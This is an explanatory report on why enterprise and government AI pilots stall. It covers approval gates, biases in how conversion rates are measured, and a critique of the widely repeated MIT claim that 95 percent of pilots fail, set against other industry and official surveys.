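# AI Pilots That Stall: Attrition, Approval Delays and Forecasts of AI's Impact

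## Pilots, production and the approvals between them

Organisations rarely introduce a new AI system to everyone at once. They usually start with a pilot, a limited trial with real users or real data before any commitment to general use. For example, a hospital might try a scan-reading program in one department, or a bank might give a drafting assistant to fifty of its staff, and decide some months later whether to continue. A system is in production when it is routinely used in the organisation's real work and someone is responsible for keeping it running. Many pilots never reach production. Managers cancel some, and others continue for months without a decision. The term "pilot attrition" covers both.

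Stalled pilots matter beyond the organisations that run them because they bear on diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through organisations and the economy. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will diffuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of that debate, describes one camp that expects very capable systems to adapt themselves to each workplace and overcome obstacles to their own adoption. The other camp expects regulatory approval, legal liability for harm the systems cause, organisational change and infrastructure to slow adoption however capable the systems become. Stalled pilots are one of the few places to observe those obstacles, provided the pilot figures measure what they appear to measure.

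### Where a pilot ends

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sorts these uses into pre-deployment (still in development or purchase), pilot (a limited test), deployed and retired. A system counts as deployed if the agency is actively authorising or using it, so an authorised system with hardly any users can qualify. Agencies report a retired system for one year and may then drop it. A pilot that starts and ends between two annual lists may never be reported.

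*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), divides the path from pilot to production more finely, into four stages: pilot, managed beta, beta and live. At the pilot stage, the team has to show that the use is worth pursuing and that it can identify the risks, and the possible decisions are to proceed, change course or stop. The two beta stages test safety, first with limited numbers of users and then under real constraints. A project in beta would probably be a pilot on the American list, but an executive answering a survey might well call it "in production".

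The conversion rate is the share of a stated set of pilots that reach production by a stated date. Published figures often omit the set, the date or both. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) has a headline about pilots, but its source is a poll of more than 3,000 executives, and a share of executives is a different quantity from a share of pilots. If nine firms each run one pilot and put it into production, while a tenth runs 91 and puts none into production, 90 percent of the firms have a perfect record but only 9 percent of the pilots reached production.

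### Three outcomes that share one name

People who write about AI projects use "failure" for at least three outcomes: the system never reaches production, it reaches production but few people use it, or people use it but the organisation finds no effect on its profits.

A system that people rarely use is easy to overlook because it still counts as a success on a list of deployments. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites figures from ActivTrak, a company that monitors activity on work computers. They show that 57 percent of AI users spend under 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools, which is less than 24 minutes in a forty-hour week. Although 82 percent continue from one quarter to the next, only about 2 percent use AI consistently as part of their work. Minutes are a crude measure, since a tool that answers one hard question a week may be worth its price even if it is used for only ten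 minutes. Still, approvals can hardly be the main explanation for low use, because the system has already passed them. At most, a reviewer's conditions may have made it awkward to use.

"No measurable profit" also needs careful interpretation. An organisation that never recorded how long a task took before the pilot cannot tell afterwards whether the tool is saving money.

Writers switch between these meanings, even when they cite the same source. *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026) cites an MIT report for the claim that about 95 percent of AI initiatives fail to reach production, while *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites it for 95 percent of pilots having no measurable effect on profit and loss. *The Deployment Wall* also lists that figure in a table with findings on projects that miss production, firms that abandon initiatives and firms that gain little value from AI. These four findings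 measure different outcomes, which could move in opposite directions.

### The gates

An approval gate is a point where a project must wait for permission. The gates and their order vary between organisations, but a typical sequence is as follows.

| Gate | What the reviewers check | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether attackers could steal data through the system or misuse it | The head of information security, or the official who authorises systems to run |
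| Data protection | What personal data the system handles, on what legal basis, and what harm could follow | The data protection or privacy officer |
| Legal | Contracts, copyright, equality law and, in government, public law | The organisation's lawyers, usually by advising against |
| Procurement | Whether the purchase follows the buying rules, and whether the contract covers ownership, transparency and a change of supplier | The purchasing department |
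| Sector regulator | Whether the system meets the industry's own safety or conduct rules | An outside authority, such as a medical-device regulator |
| Budget holder | Whether the benefit justifies the running cost, and whether the money and staff exist | The executive who would pay for it |

The legal and procurement rows draw heavily on the UK government's AI Playbook, its guide for civil servants. Bird & Bird's *An “AI Playbook for the UK Government” has been released* lists the subjects on which the guide suggests taking legal advice, and Burges Salmon's *Artificial intelligence playbook for the UK government published* lists the contract terms to settle. The guide also tells teams to work with their purchasing colleagues from the start. This is sensible because buying rules do not always make clear when the other checks are due. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that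 US guidance on AI, added to existing federal purchasing rules, leaves agencies and vendors struggling to tell when in a purchase to do the risk assessments.

In US agencies, security review is separate from approval of the AI use. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB states that accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace the authorisation that every government information system needs, so a project must obtain both. The memorandum also requires the largest agencies to convene a board that includes the cybersecurity, privacy, legal and budget offices, which might let a project face several reviewers in one meeting instead of waiting for each separately.

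Sector regulators matter only in some industries, and they step in at different times. Software that reads medical scans generally needs clearance before a company may sell it for that purpose, whereas a bank's supervisors more often examine afterwards how the bank controls its models. A pilot can also stop at the budget gate without anyone finding fault with the system. The UK government's page *How the alpha phase works*, on the prototype stage of digital services, tells teams to continue only if they are confident that the service is cost-effective and that they will have the money and people to deliver it.

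Some approvals come before the pilot. CDDO requires officials to sign off the privacy and equality assessments before any real user uses a service. American federal rules require less before a pilot of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum risk practices if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where it can. Pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and the signature of a named person who accepts the risk can all wait until the agency wants to use the system regularly.

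The timing of a review affects the conversion rate from pilot to production, even when the projects are the same. Suppose four of ten proposals would fail a privacy review. If the review comes before the pilots, six start and all six can reach production, a rate of 100 percent. If it comes afterwards, ten start and the same six can reach production, a rate of 60 percent. Rules that make pilots easy to begin will tend to produce more pilots that stall.

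### What five lenient gates do

A series of reviews can stop most projects even when each review approves most of the projects that reach it. If there are five reviews and each approves 80 percent, about 33 percent of projects (0.8⁵) pass all five.

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. That probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the participants consistently kept their answers within this limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the combined chance. A manager who knows that each office usually says yes is likely to overestimate the chance that all of them will approve a project.

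The calculation has a long history in the study of government. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used a model of this kind to argue that the success of any federal programme is something of a paradox, given how many approvals it needs. Alexander (1989) concluded in *Improbable Implementation* that the model's result depended on its assumptions, that its pass probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes are carried out.

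The 80 percent pass rate above is also invented, and the 33 percent depends heavily on how the gates work. If all the gates catch the same weak fifth of projects, 80 percent get through. If instead every refused project can revise its plans and try once more at the same odds, 96 percent eventually pass each gate and about 82 percent survive all five. At six weeks a review, the survivors then spend an average of 35 weeks under review, compared with 30 if they had passed every gate at the first attempt. So equally strict reviewers can stop most projects or merely delay most of them, depending largely on whether a refusal is final.

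### The snapshot error

Delay also lowers the measured conversion rate, because recent pilots have not had time to reach production. If a firm starts ten pilots on the first day of every quarter, and half of them reach production after exactly three quarters, its true conversion rate is 50 percent. By the end of the first year it has started 40 pilots, but only the 20 from the first two quarters have had time to finish, and ten of those are in production. Someone who counts on that day finds 10 of 40 in production and reports a rate of 25 percent.

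A year later the same count gives 30 of 80, or 37.5 percent. The figure is higher because a larger share of the pilots have had time to finish, not because the firm has improved. Had the firm started twice as many pilots in the second year, the figure would have been 40 of 120, or 33 percent, so starting more pilots can make a firm look worse at getting them into production. Counting only pilots old enough to have finished avoids this problem. At the end of the first year there were 20 of these, and 10 were in production, or 50 percent.

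Drug researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because their trials take years. In *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)*, Paller, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed the leaders of early trials that combined cancer drugs. Regulators had approved 2 of the 113 combinations by the survey date, under 2 percent. After adjusting for combinations still in progress, the researchers estimated an approval rate of 12.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 25.5. The interval is wide because only three combinations had a known approval outcome.

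Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, had far more data, covering over 40,000 industry-sponsored drug development paths. They exclude programmes still in progress from the denominator and count a programme with no updates as terminated after 360, 540 or 900 days, depending on its phase. Even so, the same records gave an approval rate of 13.8 percent when they traced each programme from beginning to end and 6.9 percent when they multiplied the success rates of the separate phases. The two rates differ because data on some phases were missing.

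The time limit for silent programmes would matter even more for AI pilots, because organisations often neither deploy nor cancel them. If the firm above never formally cancels its dead pilots, then excluding everything "in progress" excludes all the failures and leaves a conversion rate of 10 out of 10. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should adopt AI, recommends that each pilot have one observable condition that triggers deployment and another that ends the pilot. It warns that a pilot without these conditions can become a recurring cost. Such a pilot is also impossible to count as a success or a failure.

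### Losses worth having

Some pilots should end without a rollout, because organisations run them to find out whether a system will help. If a pilot could not lead to a decision to stop, the money would be better spent on the rollout. *How the alpha phase works* tells teams to expect to throw away lots of the ideas they test. In *Deciding not to build a new service* (2025), designers at the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, give reasons for stopping: an existing service already meets the need, a policy change would solve the problem better, a legal or technical barrier stands in the way, or the cost is out of proportion to the value. When one project in asylum operations was stopped, the team's research still went into guidance that other staff use.

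Experience with ordinary software suggests that AI pilots should often end in a decision not to proceed. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) cites reports from several large technology companies that 10 to 20 percent of their ideas succeed. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) assembled 318 past website experiments that compared a new version of a page with the original. The new version won 137 times, the original won 113 times, and 68 tests were inconclusive, so fewer than half of the changes were clear improvements. AI pilots usually cost more than website tests, so firms ought to choose them more carefully and succeed more often. But a firm that reports a 100 percent success rate has probably been piloting things it had already decided to buy.

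A low conversion rate therefore cannot show by itself that approvals are doing damage, and people disagree about how much they matter. In a White House (2025) announcement of new policies, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said federal agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", which the policies were meant to remove. RAND, a US research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers in 2024 about why AI projects fail. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) summarises the five root causes RAND identified, which do not include approvals: poor leadership, poor data, chasing new technology for its own sake, too little investment in infrastructure, and problems too hard for current AI. But engineers mostly see the technical work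 on a project, and a project that fails because of bad data never reaches legal review. The same paper cites a survey of 2,525 decision-makers in which firms with AI experience reported more trouble with regulatory compliance than newcomers did, as one would expect if approvals mostly affect projects that get far enough to need them.

Approvals may have affected a stalled project in one of three ways. They may have caused the loss of a system that worked in its trial, which was abandoned while waiting for permission or after being refused it. They may have only delayed the system, in which case it should reach production later, perhaps after a snapshot has already counted it as a failure. Or they may have stopped a project that deserved to be stopped, in which case there should be a record of a fault that the pilot or the reviewers found. Telling these apart requires the date of each decision,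 the reason for it and some knowledge of what happened afterwards, which surveys of executives seldom collect.

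## The MIT report and its claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The best-known figure on stalled AI pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report dated July 2025. Its four authors worked with Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and designs infrastructure for AI agents. The report opens by claiming that 95 percent of organisations are getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite investing $30–40 billion in it. In August 2025 the business press turned this into "95 percent of AI pilots fail", and writers were still repeating that in October 2026. The report's own data suggest a success rate closer to one in four, with a very wide margin of error.

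From January to June 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives. They do not name the organisations, and for most figures they do not say which of these sources they used. They warn that organisations willing to discuss their troubles with AI may differ from those that refuse.

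### Rebuilding the funnel

The closest evidence to a conversion rate is a chart that follows general chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, and systems for specific tasks, which organisations build or buy from vendors.

| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific systems |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the chart never states what its percentages are percentages of. The report's summary shows that, for task-specific systems, they are percentages of organisations: 60 percent evaluated the systems, 20 percent piloted them and 5 percent reached production. So 80 of every 100 organisations never ran a pilot, and 5 of the 20 that did, or 25 percent, succeeded. The 95 percent "failure rate" that Challapally and colleagues attach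 to this chart counts the 80 that never ran a pilot as failures. For chatbots, they put the rate from pilot to implementation at about 83 percent. The chart gives 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, so they either used unrounded figures or made a mistake.

Even 25 percent is a share of organisations, not of pilots. The share of pilots that succeeded could be much lower or higher, depending on how many the successful and unsuccessful organisations each ran. For example, if the five successful organisations each put ten pilots into production and the other 15 each ran one that failed, 50 of 65 pilots, or 77 percent, would have succeeded. The interview script included questions about how many generative AI pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it had since deployed at scale. Totals for the answers would give the share of pilots, but the report doesn't include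 them.

The sample is also small. Wiblin (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the 5 percent probably rests on the 52 interviews alone, in which case it represents two or three organisations. About ten of those interviewed would have run a pilot. With three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Even if all 205 interviewees and survey respondents had answered, there would have been about 41 pilots and ten successes, giving an interval of roughly 14 to 39 percent. Both intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume a random sample.

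The report also defines success in three different ways. In the summary, the 5 percent are organisations that "reached production". In a note to the chart, they are organisations with a tool that users or executives said had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. A system that staff use every day for a modest benefit would meet the first definition but not the second. The note covers only task-specific systems, so the gap between 83 and 25 percent may be partly due to an easier standard for chatbots.

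### Five claims with one number

Challapally and colleagues use the 5 percent, or the 95 percent that remains, for several different claims.

| Claim in the report | What it counts | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of organisations get zero return | Organisations | Any return at all |
| 5 percent of integrated pilots extract millions in value | Pilots | Millions in value |
| 5 percent of custom tools reach production | Tools | Reaching production |
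| 5 percent of organisations implemented a task-specific system | Organisations, including those that never tried | A marked and sustained effect |
| 5 percent of enterprises have AI in their workflows at scale | Enterprises | Integration at scale |

Only the fourth has a supporting chart. The first is the boldest, and Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, looked for its basis and found none. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach (2025) pointed out that an organisation can miss a "marked and sustained" effect and still earn some return, so failure on the chart does not mean zero return. The interviewers had asked whether organisations had seen a measurable return, and Werbach argued that the report would surely have said so if 95 percent had answered no.

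The chatbot figures make the first claim even harder to believe. Two in five organisations had implemented a chatbot, and Challapally and colleagues accept that these tools make individuals more productive, but they set this aside because it does not show up in profit and loss. Wiblin replies that a competently run firm should be able to turn more productive staff into profit. That is plausible over a few years, but the data do not show whether any of these firms had done it by mid-2025.

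The chart has a caveat beside it that the figures are "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews, not official company reporting. That is reasonable for a chart showing that chatbots get through pilots more often than custom systems. Werbach objected that "directionally accurate" cannot sensibly apply to specific factual claims like "95 percent" and "zero", and called on NANDA to release the full data or retract the report.

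### How the number spread

The number took its familiar form in *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), published in Fortune magazine on 18 August 2025. Estrada wrote that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing and that about 5 percent achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a much stricter test than the one in the chart. Estrada also reported that the research included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report.

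Technology shares fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, named two supposed triggers, the report and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI start-ups. Kahn suspected that investors were looking for reasons to sell, since earlier surveys with similarly bleak figures had not moved the market. The report's own effect on share prices is therefore hard to judge.

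Few people could check the claim at the time. Werbach found a form on NANDA's website instead of the report, filled it in and received nothing. He then came across the document in a LinkedIn post. Wiblin says the report was not publicly available anywhere when the story spread, but the Internet Archive's records show it on an MIT site from 18 August, the day of Estrada's article, until 16 September.

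The technology analysts Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic later traced the number to its source. They also arrived at 25 percent for organisations that had run a pilot, and suggested a range of 10 to 40 percent after putting the problem to several AI models. Azhar sent questions to the report's two MIT-based authors, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, but got no reply. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, did reply, and said the report was a preliminary piece, not peer reviewed, that the researchers had posted briefly to invite feedback. In December 2025 MIT's head of media relations confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and described the work as unpublished. Neither of them defended or retracted the figure.

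The phrase "MIT study" remained in use after these clarifications. In July 2026, *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered* (James, 2026) still presented the number as MIT's own finding. In September, Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to reconstruct the number from the report and could not.

Both the number and the explanation for the failures have changed in later accounts. Challapally and colleagues mainly blame software that does not learn from its users. Kahn says people and organisations did not understand how to use the tools properly, and James blames the people deploying the technology. By October 2026, *AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration* (Blake, 2026) was running under a headline that 95 percent of pilots fail on data integration, although the MIT report lists data among the popular explanations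 it calls myths.

### What the authors blame

Challapally and colleagues argue that the core barrier is learning, "not infrastructure, regulation, or talent". They say most generative AI systems do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve with use. One of their examples is a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. She kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it and thought its output was better. But she did not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. If cases like hers are typical, faster legal and security reviews would save few pilots.

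The report's evidence on barriers is weaker than the claim. The researchers asked executives and users at the 52 organisations to rate how often they met various obstacles, on a scale from 1 to 10, and a chart shows the top five. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, followed by concerns about output quality. The other three were poor user experience, lack of executive sponsorship and difficulty managing change. Legal, security and procurement reviews are not among the five. That counts somewhat against approvals as the main cause, but it is unclear from the report whether respondents could choose them. The ratings also measure frequency, so a security review that happens once and ends the project would score low.

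The appendix further weakens the claim by listing regulatory constraints among the factors the research did "not fully" address. According to Estrada, executives often blamed regulation or the models' performance. They may have been wrong, since it is easier to blame a regulator than one's own planning. But to show that, the researchers would have needed to examine some refused or delayed projects, and the report describes none.

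The report also gives more than one main cause. The summary calls learning the "core barrier", unwillingness to adopt tops the ratings, and a later chapter calls organisational design the dominant barrier. Some of the interviews hint that approvals play a part too. One buyer complained that "most vendors don't get how our approvals or data flows work", and another would not risk mixing client data with someone else's model, whatever the vendor promised. Both remarks come from a passage on choosing vendors, so they concern systems that might never have reached a pilot.

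Legal constraints could also contribute to failures indirectly. Kahn notes that some large organisations, especially in regulated industries, feel they must build their own tools for legal and privacy reasons. Challapally and colleagues found that about 67 percent of tools from outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33 percent of internal builds. If both points are right, privacy rules push firms towards the option that fails more often, and a survey would then record bad software as the cause.

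The 67 and 33 percent figures are doubtful, however. Estrada and Kahn both wrote that internal builds succeed one-third as often as purchased systems, but by the report's figures they succeed half as often. The figures may also be shares of all deployments rather than success rates, since a table in the report gives them as 66 and 33 under the heading "% of Deployments", and they add up to almost 100. Turning such shares into success rates requires knowing how many systems firms tried to build and how many they tried to buy, and the authors say they lack precise data on this. If the figures are success rates, they are hard to reconcile with the chart, where only a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, though the chart's test of success is stricter.

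The report's explanation for the failures also matches what NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) offers. The report lists NANDA among the frameworks that will decide which vendors can help companies succeed, and its last chapters describe a coming "Agentic Web" for which NANDA would supply early infrastructure. Wiblin adds that all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, and that the report does not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results, and Werbach guessed that the authors were doing their best without appreciating academic standards, but Raynovich suggested the report was a marketing exercise. Raynovich's firm has its own stake because it has a database of more than 130 corporate AI case studies, which Raynovich admits is tilted towards successes. Those successes are compatible with a high failure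 rate, since nobody knows how many attempts they came from.

This commercial interest casts more doubt on the report's diagnosis than on its funnel figures. A team selling a solution had little reason to invent a 25 percent success rate that it never calculated, but it had a strong reason to blame missing memory for stalled pilots. That explanation can at least be tested. The report describes Microsoft and OpenAI as already adding memory to their assistants in 2025. If pilots stalled because tools lacked memory, conversion rates should have risen sharply as it was added. If approvals were the constraint, better tools would have faced the same wait.

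### Ninety days and nine months

In the MIT report, the top performers among mid-sized companies reported an average of 90 days from pilot to full implementation, while enterprises, defined as firms with over $100 million in annual revenue, took nine months or longer. Enterprises also ran the most pilots and had the lowest conversion rates. The comparison of times exaggerates the effect of size because it sets the best mid-sized firms against large firms in general.

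Nine months is long enough for the snapshot error to matter. A large firm that started a pilot in October 2024 and took nine months would have finished in July 2025, just after the research ended. The report also measured returns six months after the pilot, so only projects that finished their pilots by December 2024 could have a full six months of results. It acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success. The size of the understatement depends on when the pilots began, and the report gives no start dates.

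Approvals could explain the longer delays at large firms, which are more likely to have separate security, privacy, legal and purchasing departments. But large firms also have more old software to connect and more staff to train, which would take time even if nobody had to give permission. The MIT report cites public procurement records in which it took between two and eighteen months to get from a request for proposals to implementation. It does not show how much of that time, or of the nine months, was spent waiting for decisions rather than doing the work.

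One of their findings seems to conflict with their dismissal of regulation and legal risk. The most effective buyers, they write, "no longer wait for perfect use cases or central approval", and let managers close to the work choose tools and lead the rollout. Central approval may mean sign-off from a central AI team that picks projects, in which case lawyers and security staff would still have to agree. But if not waiting for approval helped these firms, then approval delays do affect results.

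## What other surveys count, and what they find

The MIT report's success rate for task-specific systems probably rests on about ten organisations that had run a pilot. Larger surveys have since asked managers about the same problem, and their numbers differ much less than their published conclusions suggest. One group of investors describes an "acute struggle" to get AI products from experiment to production, while a consultancy calls the idea that AI never gets past the pilot stage a "popular misconception".

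Five of the surveys come from companies that sell advice on AI or invest in it. The largest, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), covers managers who work directly on their organisations' AI projects. Bain's *Executive Survey* and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) also come from consultancies. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Jones, 2025) reports results from ISG, a technology research and advisory firm. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) reports a survey of large companies done for Madrona, a venture capital firm that funds AI start-ups.

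Economists have asked a simpler question, whether a firm uses AI at all, in samples that resemble the whole economy. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) did this in four countries, mostly through surveys that central banks run. It also cites the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses.

| Survey | When | Sample | What it counts | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
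| Deloitte | Aug–Sept 2025 | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | Respondents whose organisation has put at least 40% of its AI experiments into production | 25%; 54% expected to get there within three to six months | Sells AI consulting |
| Jones, for ISG | 2025 | Summary gives no figure | Prioritised use cases in full production | 31%, double the 2024 share | Sells advice on AI and technology suppliers |
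| Bain | July–Sept 2025 | 197 respondents | Pilots that have reached scale, by type of work | 40% in software development, 32% in customer service | Sells AI consulting |
| Fu and colleagues, for Madrona | May 2026 | 150 directors and executives at firms with revenue of at least $500 million | Respondents whose firm turned fewer than half its pilots into scaled deployments in 12 months | 83% | Invests in AI start-ups |
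| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Respondents whose organisation is scaling AI | 44%, up from 38% a year earlier | Sells AI consulting |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firms that use AI | 69% | Central banks and universities |
| US Census Bureau | Dec 2025 | US businesses | Businesses that use AI | 18% | Official statistics |

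Only ISG and Bain publish a share of use cases or pilots. Deloitte and Madrona publish shares of respondents, grouped by how many of their pilots succeeded. McKinsey's figure does not count pilots, so an organisation can be "scaling" AI after one success and fifty failures.

### From Deloitte's question to the headlines

Deloitte asked respondents to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, had moved into production. A quarter put the share at 40 percent or more. These answers are guesses by senior people about a mixed set of projects, some of which may have been very small.

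That result is compatible with a wide range of success rates for pilots. The top quarter of organisations put 40 to 100 percent of their experiments into production, and the rest put in less than 40 percent. If every organisation ran the same number of experiments, the overall share could be anywhere from 10 to 55 percent. If the numbers differed, the range would be wider.

In its January 2026 press release, Deloitte (2026) correctly reported that 25 percent of respondents had moved 40 percent or more of their pilots into production. By September, a headline in The News International had changed this to only 25 percent of pilots reaching production. The article gives both percentages, but concludes that most investment in AI is stuck in "permanent pilot hell". Deloitte asked about the number of experiments, not the money spent on them. Since abandoned experiments are often the small ones,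 the share of money stuck in pilots could be much lower than the share of projects.

TechCentral.ie's *AI trials flopping due to lack of dedication, says Deloitte* (2026) has a headline that contradicts its text. The article rules out both faulty technology and a lack of commitment among staff, and points to the cost of infrastructure, integration, security controls and maintenance.

### Whether the 54 percent arrived

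In Deloitte's survey, conducted in August and September 2025, 54 percent of respondents expected to have at least 40 percent of their experiments in production within three to six months. If they were right, they reached that level by about March 2026. Deloitte's press release cited this expectation as a sign that the path to value was "clear and achievable".

Deloitte published its next edition in October 2026. The headline finding in the press release, *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), was faster decision-making. The online summary, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, lists seven key findings from 3,500 leaders, but not the share of experiments in production, which had led the January edition.

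The findings that do appear are hard to compare with January's. The share of organisations reporting revenue gains from AI rose from 20 to 28 percent. In January 34 percent were "starting to" deeply transform their business, and in October 25 percent were "deeply transforming" it, which may be a fall or just a stricter wording. In January 84 percent of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI. In October 60 percent had done so "to at least a moderate degree", but only 15 percent extensively or completely. Deloitte probably changed the cut-off, since nearly half of all companies are unlikely to have redesigned their jobs in a year.

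Madrona's May 2026 survey, taken about two months after the deadline, gives a rough outside check. In the previous 12 months, 17 percent of its firms had converted at least half of their pilots, and another 48 percent had converted between 25 and 49 percent. If the second group were spread evenly across that range, about 19 percent of all firms would fall between 40 and 49 percent, and about 36 percent would meet Deloitte's 40 percent mark. For that share to reach 54 percent, more than three-quarters of the second group would need to have converted at least 40 percent of their pilots. That is possible but unlikely, although the two surveys covered different firms and Madrona counted only one year of pilots.

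There were also reasons to doubt the forecast when Deloitte published it. Most respondents to the same survey thought the key challenges facing their priority AI projects would take more than a year to resolve, which is hard to reconcile with the share of successful organisations doubling in six months. Managers in other surveys have been too optimistic about AI, or at least about its timing. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Deloitte's 25 percent most likely rose, but to well below 54 percent.

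### Between a fifth and two-fifths

Most of the firms in Madrona's 83 percent converted some of their pilots, though the figure sounds almost as bleak as MIT's 95 percent. The full answers were as follows.

| Share of pilots converted in 12 months | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 35% |
| 25–49% | 48% |
| 50–74% | 16% |
| 75% or more | 1% |

The average conversion rate per firm is about 21 percent if every firm is at the bottom of its band, about 46 percent at the top, and 33 percent at the midpoint. The midpoint figure is close to ISG's 31 percent of use cases and within Bain's range, from about a fifth in many kinds of work to 40 percent in software development. It is also not far from the 25 percent that the MIT chart implies for organisations that piloted a task-specific system.

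Bain and Madrona disagree mainly about tone. Bain is right that plenty of pilots reach production, and its survey contradicts the popular version of the MIT claim. But even in Bain's best category, 60 percent of pilots fall short of scale, which is roughly Fu and colleagues' complaint. Both firms also have an interest in how they describe the problem, since Bain is a consultancy that gains by telling clients their competitors are already succeeding, and Madrona is an investor that gains by showing founders a gap that a good start-up could close.

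All of these rates have flaws. ISG counts only use cases that companies had prioritised, so its rate leaves out ideas that managers dropped early and is probably too high. The snapshot error may explain part of the rate's doubling since 2024, because it can make a firm appear to improve as its projects age even if its performance hasn't changed. Bain writes of "pilots" in one sentence and "use cases" in the next, but a use case that a company launched without a pilot would count only as a use case.

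Madrona's rate may be too low as a measure of how often firms end up with working AI. Fu and colleagues asked why pilots had failed to become full contracts with a vendor, and 17 percent of respondents put building the tool in-house among their top three reasons, while 30 percent named price or a cheaper competitor. In those cases the start-up lost a sale, but the company may well have put a similar system into production. Some pilots from the survey year were also probably still undecided, since only 52 percent of purchases went from first meeting to signed contract in under six months, and 17 percent took more than nine.

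*Adoption Telemetry* cites a well-known finding by S&P Global Market Intelligence that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17 to 42 percent in one year. Companies that start many more experiments can abandon more of them and still put more into production, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that things are getting worse. Formally cancelling stalled pilots also adds to the recorded failures, though it probably helps the company. The same paper cites a Gartner prediction that companies will cancel over 40 percent of projects with AI agents by the end of 2027. Gartner published no derivation for that number, so it is a forecast rather than a measurement.

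Large firms can be further along with AI and still abandon a larger share of their pilots. McKinsey found that 54 percent of organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI, against a third of smaller ones. In the MIT report, large firms had the lowest conversion rates. A large firm that runs a hundred pilots and keeps ten has a poor conversion rate but is further along than a small firm that has tried one.

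### How many firms use AI at all

The conversion rates above apply only to firms that run pilots, which are a selected group. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of US businesses were using AI in December 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered and what they were asked. The typical American business is small, while more than a third of McKinsey's 2026 respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

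Yotzov and colleagues were more careful than most about who answered their survey. Staff of the Atlanta Federal Reserve and the University of Nottingham recruit the American and British panels by telephone, confirm each person's position, and do not pay respondents. The paper cites research in which up to 80 percent of respondents to some paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors. Its 69 percent figure is still much higher than the Census figure, perhaps partly because its definition is broad enough that a firm can qualify by using AI to generate text or pictures.

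Adoption can spread quickly even when most pilots fail. The Census figure rose from 5 percent in February 2024 to 18 percent in December 2025, though changes in how the Census Bureau asks the question may account for part of the rise. Businesses expected it to reach 21 percent over the following six months, far short of the doubling that Deloitte's respondents expected. The two surveys measure different things, but the comparison suggests that Deloitte's respondents are unusual. Executives in the four-country survey were also cautious about the longer term, expecting the share of firms using AI to rise from 69 to 75 percent over three years.

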